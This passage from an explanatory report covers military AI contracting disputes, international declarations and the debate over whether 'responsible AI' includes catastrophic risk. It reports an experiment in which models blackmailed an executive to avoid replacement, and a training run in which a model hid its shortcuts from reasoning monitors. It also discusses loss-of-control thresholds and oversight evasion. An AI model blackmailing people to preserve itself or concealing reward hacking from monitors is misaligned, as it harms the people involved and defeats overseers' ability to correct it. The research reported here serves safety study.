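By then the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a new policy. In the department's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth included a passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", with the subtitle "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The passage rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

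This almost reverses the meaning of "responsible", which in 2020 described restraints that the department placed on itself and in the 2026 passage describes a product without the supplier's restraints. Elsewhere in the memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement that isn't in statute. On its face, that power covers the five principles, which are only policy.

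The memo neither mentions nor repeals the principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth also left the preference for human control over weapons in place, but warned that commanders might now read it differently or ignore it. Nine months later, the GAO was still treating the tenets as current guidance. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to clarify who oversees the work and to address the staff shortage, but had done neither as of October 22. The principles therefore seem to survive as advice that few people are assigned to apply. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, told NPR that the tenets were never a formal department instruction.

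The order on contracts has had more effect. Nolan reports that OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have all accepted such terms. It is less clear whether the clause is now standard in every AI contract. The Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language on October 20, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates with a different purpose, to carry out mandatory White House orders that language models be "truth-seeking" and politically neutral.

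### Two answers from suppliers

Google accepted, and in April 2026 it signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, which relays a report by The Information. The contract states that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but also that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, reads "is not intended for" as a preference that the government could ignore without breaching the contract. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. OpenAI said it had kept full control of its safety systems in its own deal two months earlier, but it has published only part of that contract.

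A letter against the deal, signed by more than 600 Google employees, reached the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the day the company signed the contract. The employees argued that Google can't know what the military does with its models on a classified network, so the only way to avoid contributing to serious harm is to refuse all classified work. A company spokesperson called the contract an extension of one from November and said Google still agreed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In a memo to staff, Google said it "proudly" works with the military. The letter later gathered about a thousand signatures, but employees told Nolan that they had less influence than in 2018, after years of layoffs and the closure of many internal mailing lists.

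Anthropic refused, although it had already accepted much military work. Its policy for the department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Decoder reports that the military has also used Anthropic's model, Claude, to support target selection in the war with Iran. When the department demanded "all lawful uses" in the autumn of 2025, Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

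On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that he would label it a "supply chain risk" unless it agreed within three days. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the second implied that the military couldn't do without a company that the first called a danger to it. On February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

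The case for the Pentagon is that elected governments decide how to fight wars, within laws that legislatures make and courts apply. If a supplier can add its own limits, an officer in the middle of an operation has to wonder whether a lawful order breaks the supplier's terms of service. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. The argument is good where the law is adequate, but the law on surveillance has a known gap. American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and could use AI to assemble it into detailed profiles of millions of people, so a limit based only on legality would allow much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

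The district court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and that the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude. This supports the Google employees' argument about classified work. A contract term still has some force, because government lawyers read contracts and officials may hesitate to break one. But it depends on the customer's honesty. Filters built into a model don't depend on it in the same way, so Google's promise to adjust its filters on request may matter more than the wording about what its system is "intended" for.

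Courts have ruled differently on the two statutes behind the designation. On August 27 the district court ruled that the government had misused one of them, had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The judge accepted that the department may buy from whomever it likes. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, finding that it was the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C.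 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, based on three earlier cases. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. A supplier that insists on its own limits on use now risks losing much more than the contract in question.

### Agreements between states

Governments have also tried to agree on limits. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at the first summit. None of the resulting texts is legally binding.

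| Text | What it asks of states | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Write national strategies and principles for military AI, and keep humans responsible for decisions | About 60 countries, including the US and China |
| US Political Declaration, final text November 2023 | Review weapons for legality, train personnel, test systems for defined uses, and be able to deactivate them | 58 countries by late 2024, without China or Russia |
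| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Keep appropriate human involvement in the use of force, and human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | About 60 countries, including the US but not China |
| Pathways to action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Affirm human responsibility for AI weapons, set clear chains of command, assess risks and test thoroughly | 35 of the 85 countries present, without the US or China |

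The Political Declaration largely restates the Pentagon's five principles for other countries, including the principle that militaries should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Its first version, from February 2023, also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US dropped that sentence from the final version, but a similar one later appeared in the Seoul text.

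Support fell as the texts became more specific, and by 2026 neither of the two leading AI powers would sign. The wording can't fully explain this, because the A Coruña principles contain little that the US hadn't already recommended to others in 2023, and the summit took place less than a month after Hegseth's memo. Signatures are also a poor guide to conduct, since none of these texts includes a way to check what an army does.

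Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but have not agreed on binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement. The US has generally preferred non-binding measures, and Russia has resisted binding rules.

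## Does responsible AI include catastrophic risk or push it aside?

The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI address loss of control, at least in part. For civilian AI, people disagree about whether "responsible AI" covers loss of control and other catastrophic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm, up to human extinction.

### Four positions

Microsoft and Google treat safety as part of responsible AI. Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone* acknowledges that a widely accepted definition of AI responsibility "has remained elusive", then lists the company's rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, among its work on responsibility. Google also presents its tests of the Gemini 3 model for severe risks as an example of "Responsible AI in action". The argument for a single programme is practical, because a team building an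 agent has one launch date and somebody has to check the agent for both biased output and help with cyberattacks before then. Some faults also belong under both headings. For example, an agent that carries on after its user tells it to stop is both an unreliable product and a small case of lost control.

Many safety researchers think that a broad programme dilutes catastrophic risk or leaves it out. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarises the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape human control and cause extinction. For anyone who thinks this even modestly likely, a review of a product's intended uses comes too late, because building the model is itself dangerous. A long list of concerns also lets a company report progress on those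 that are easiest to measure. Microsoft can measure how a hiring tool's results differ between groups, but nobody has an equally good test of whether a far more capable model would accept being shut down.

The dates give this position some support. Both companies had AI principles by 2018, but Google published its first frontier framework only in May 2024 and Microsoft only in February 2025. But the models of 2018 could hardly have helped anyone build a weapon, so the companies had little to test.

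Ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, and the linguist Emily Bender have nearly the opposite complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument". They argue that speculative catastrophes draw limited money, talent and attention away from harms that AI already does, often to people with little power. Those people then have to wait for justice until somebody has dealt with risks that may never materialise. They add that talk of extinction may suit AI companies, because a rule about a future superintelligence costs them little today, unlike a rule against discrimination by hiring software they already sell.

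Andrew Ng wants to drop the term "AI safety." In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (Ng, 2025), he compares AI to a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it. He wants to stop harmful applications, such as deepfake pornography made without consent, and he thinks the term "responsible AI" puts that duty on the people who build and use AI applications. Ng accepts that makers have to build safety into some products, such as airplanes, because an unsafe airplane is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot.

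Whether Ng is right therefore depends on whether AI is more like a laptop or an airplane, and one experiment supports the airplane comparison. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies, with harmless business goals. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, without being told to. The researchers had contrived the situation to leave the models few other options, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real office. But the experiment shows that harm can come from the model as well as from the user's intentions.

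Developers can also cause such problems before any customer builds an application. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

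Ng could reply that a model can blackmail people only if somebody gives it an email account, which is a good reason to review applications. But the reviewer still needs to know how the model tends to behave, and that depends on how its developer trained it.

### Does including catastrophic risk change decisions?

If Microsoft and Google are right, putting catastrophic risk under responsible AI should affect what they build and release. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, grew out of commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024. It tracks five abilities:

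- helping someone to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- helping someone to carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks
- advanced autonomy, including AI research without human help
- undermining human control (loss of control)
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour at scale

Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks for general skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, because it regards these as precursors of the dangerous abilities. It does this during and after training and before release, then at least every six months. Models with frontier abilities go through a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out everything a model can do, for example by giving it extra training or connecting it to tools. They then rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical. For advanced autonomy, the levels are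 roughly these:

| Level | What the model can do by itself | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks that take a person less than an hour | Ordinary responsible AI rules |
| Medium | Tasks worth a few hours of work, with human help for complex errors | Ordinary responsible AI rules |
| High | Several days' worth of general work, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Further review and safeguards |
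| Critical | All of AI research and development, at a fraction of the human cost | Further review and safeguards |

Microsoft won't release a model rated high or critical until safeguards have brought the rating down to medium or low. If it can't reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause development and deployment. As written, this is stricter than the fairness rules for the hiring tool, where the team picked its own targets and could sometimes release a tool that missed them. But the risk levels are qualitative, and senior executives or their delegates make the final decision.

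Microsoft has set no levels for loss of control or harmful manipulation. It is still researching how to test for both before release and how much risk to accept. Its promise to pause therefore has no defined trigger for loss of control, the danger that many safety researchers worry about most.

Microsoft added those two abilities in the 2026 update. In its transparency report, Microsoft says that the update's changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". Perhaps staff were already watching for loss of control, or perhaps adding it to the list made no difference, so its presence there is weak evidence that Microsoft's decisions have changed. The framework's change log links the update to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to new laws in California and New York, so loss of control may be on the list more because of regulation than because of the idea of responsible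 AI.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is more specific about loss of control. It sets a threshold for models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out their "significantly undermining human control". Once a model reaches this threshold, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. If that risk is too high, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

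Google is less strict about development. It requires adequate security for a model above the threshold, but it tests other safeguards only for outside release and high-risk internal use, so it can apparently keep training a model that fails the test. When it assesses misuse, Google also considers whether a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This makes sense for a single launch, because the extra harm may be small, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

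In September 2026, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long chapter on loss of control. It found that AI had automated some parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly accelerated that research from end to end. Google did assess the risk of loss of control, but outsiders can't easily tell how much that risk contributed to the restriction, compared with cyberattacks or other misuse.

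Microsoft has also drafted a code for how its models should behave. The Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This addresses loss of control more directly than the framework does. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Checking whether a model follows the code will also require the tests that the framework leaves to research.

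### Do the concerns compete for attention?

The distraction argument is partly a testable claim about how people think. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they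 would matter. If reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms, those who read about it should rate present harms lower than the control group does.

The headlines about existential threats mostly did not make participants less concerned about present harms. They raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential threats by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capacity to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June increase could easily be due to chance. In June, participants generally thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

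One result from May fits the distraction argument better. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for testing many hypotheses, this drop just missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). The larger June study found no such drop.

The experiments are good evidence against a large, immediate effect on readers, but they showed people only five headlines in a single sitting and did not measure the effect of years of news coverage. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from them that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

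They also can't show what happens to money or staff. A person can start worrying about extinction without worrying any less about bias, but a research post or an hour of a minister's time usually goes to one or the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Finding out would require tracking the budgets and hiring of laboratories, funders and regulators over several years.

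People who want action on catastrophic risk may also have reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that messages about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern.

### Are the two fields separate?

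A single programme would be easier to run if ethics and safety researchers already worked on the same problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. One of the two researchers labelled each paper with the risks it addresses and the remedies it proposes.

They found considerable overlap. Researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can explain, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and deliberate misuse. But they often approach the same subject for different reasons. In ethics, explanations help people hold someone accountable after a system fails, while safety researchers study the inside of a model mainly to prevent the failure. Their methods also differ. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in their work, which safety researchers almost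 never do. Only the safety papers deal with monitoring a model's written reasoning.

The two sets of papers have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may have contributed by making scientific prose more uniform.

The samples aren't quite comparable. The ethics papers are the full proceedings of two conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew on an earlier review and on papers from 35 organisations and individual researchers. The samples leave out blog posts, where safety researchers do much of their arguing, and ethics papers from other venues, including much work in law and philosophy. Relying on the two conferences could also exaggerate the differences between the two fields, since a conference on fairness attracts papers about fairness.

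Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers with whom and found what they call a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics research. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of these matched keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

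Some of Roytburg and Miller's own figures suggest a milder conclusion. Just over half of the authors in their data, 2,328 of 4,564, had matched keywords from both fields across their papers. Roytburg and Miller emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors account for 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so it mostly reflects how co-author networks work in general. A better measure of the separation is the share of pairs of safety and ethics authors who are within five links of each other. That share is 16.9%, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels, which is a real but modest gap.

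The two fields seem to overlap more in their subjects than in their researchers. A company that puts both under one heading therefore still has to hire both kinds of expert and get them to work together, because a team of fairness specialists won't necessarily know how to test a model for deception. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against "compartmentalized coexistence", in which one group handles fairness, another handles alignment, and nobody asks how the two interact. Microsoft's arrangement partly fits this description. Its frontier framework covers dangerous abilities, and leaves bias in the same models to its general programme and to the customers who build on them.

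### What governments call it

Governments at first spoke of responsible AI and catastrophic risk together. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and called for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the aim was "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI.

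Safety was much less prominent at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the final statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the statement. India named its February 2026 meeting in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Its declaration was mostly about access to AI and its benefits, with "secure and trusted AI" as one of seven themes. Ng had welcomed Vance's emphasis on opportunity and hoped that "responsible AI" would replace "AI safety", but governments mostly chose other terms.

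Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government kept severe risks on the institute's agenda while excluding bias, a present harm. This is institutional evidence of a kind surveys can't provide, but it is only one small piece, and a wish to stay close to Washington might explain the decision just as well as fear of catastrophe does.

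The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. A few months earlier, *Wired* had reported that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreements with research partners and asked the partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The removed terms covered both ethics and safety, which researchers may see as rivals. Some technical work has continued under the new name, including research with Microsoft on detecting attacks that compromise AI agents.

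New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Although its title contains both "responsible AI" and "AI safety," the law has little to do with fairness or privacy. Microsoft now uses it, along with the EU and California laws, to decide which models to screen for dangerous abilities.
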